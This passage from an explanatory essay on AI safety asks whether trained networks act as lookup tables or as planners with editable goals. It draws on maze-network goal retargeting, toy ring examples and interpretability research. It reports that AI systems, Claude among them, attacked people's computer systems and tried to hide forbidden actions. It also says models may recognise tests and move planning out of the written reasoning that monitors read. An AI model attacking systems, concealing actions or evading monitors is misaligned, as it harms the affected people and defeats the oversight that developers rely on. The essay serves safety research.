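But the marker makes this possible, and a system can have a marker without searching. The rule that compares the goal and the current cell modulo n takes its goal as a single number, and changing that number redirects the rule on every open ring. Something similar seems to be possible in trained networks. In 2023, Ulisse Mini and colleagues examined one of the maze-solving networks from the goal misgeneralization experiments and found eleven channels (sets of activations laid out like the maze) that tracked the cheese's location. By editing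 these channels, they could partly control where the agent went. They also found that the network pursued several goals depending on the context, and that its representations of the goal were redundant and spread across the network.

Conversely, a planner may have no stored preference for an engineer to edit. The Sokoban network compares paths, but its preference for short ones is a side effect of how the paths grow. Retargeting depends on whether a system has a separate, editable goal that controls all its relevant actions. Being a planner makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

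Critics of retargeting have also argued that in large problems most of the work is generating sensible candidate plans. If a network has learned to generate only plans that suited its old goal, it may not generate any good ones for a new goal. A planner on the ring that considered only routes ending in cell 0 would find no route to cell 2, even if someone moved its marker there. Others doubted that networks would contain a general search process, because rules of thumb take less computation. Defenders replied that reasoning models now use large amounts of computation on something like search before they answer. That search takes place partly in written text, so its goal may not be a single component that an engineer could replace.

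### Tracing a failure to training

On the repainted ring, the colour table and the planner both went to the wrong cell because the designer had always painted the goal red. The table's entries came from training, while the planner worked out its own route. But the planner's goal also came from training, so the fact that it plans is not enough reason to blame the program itself for the failure.

Whether a system is a lookup table or a planner affects what an investigator should look for after a bad action. A table's action corresponds to a particular entry, and the investigator can ask how that entry got there. A planner may take an action that resembles nothing in its training, and the investigator then has to find the goal and beliefs that led to it. If the developers regularly retrain a frozen system, the investigator should examine that whole process, for the reason Kenton and colleagues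 gave for the thermostat. The distinction has little bearing on whether the developers are responsible, because they chose the training environments, rewards and tests in either case.

Safety work already includes investigating why a model acted as it did. Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. According to Lindsey, explaining such behaviour often depends on knowing what was happening inside the model when it acted, or which features of the situation influenced its decision. An investigator can answer both questions without classifying the model as a lookup table or a planner.

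### What developers can act on now

In small systems, developers can choose the machinery. They can use a table and check every entry, or write a planner whose goal they can read and change. For learned systems, Hubinger and colleagues suggest a weaker version of this, training many separate systems on narrow tasks so that search brings less benefit. This gives up some of the flexibility that makes general models useful, and even a narrow system can fail as the red-seeking lander did.

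Nobody can yet give a complete account of how the largest models choose their actions. Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to work mainly towards such an account, by breaking networks into understandable components and describing how they interact. In December 2026 Lindsey reported that the team now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because developers increasingly need to catch and explain misbehaviour in current models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

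Some researchers are still optimistic about reverse-engineering. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata (2026) argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts together, and that they can now understand most individual neurons even in models with trillions of weights. If Cammarata is right, search processes and stored goals should become easier to find. But understanding individual neurons isn't enough to identify a search, because a search consists of many neurons working together over many steps. On the ring, an investigator could know what every map entry means and still not know whether the program searches the map before it moves.

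Translating internal activity into text has already helped check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. However, the training method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewards descriptions only for allowing the activations to be reconstructed, not directly for being faithful, so the descriptions may not be faithful. They may reveal that a model has recognized a test or is considering a forbidden action, but a description of its activity at one moment doesn't show how it will choose what to do, which is what distinguishes a lookup table from a planner.

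As written reasoning becomes less informative, developers need these tools more. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that reads only the text would miss any planning that has moved into the activations.

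A developer who can't tell whether a large model searches should therefore not rely on a safeguard that works only on models that don't. Closing the passage on the ring stopped the colour table from reaching cell 3 from two of the four starts, but the planner still reached it from all four. Closing the passage between cells 3 and 4 as well would have stopped both programs from reaching cell 3 from any start.
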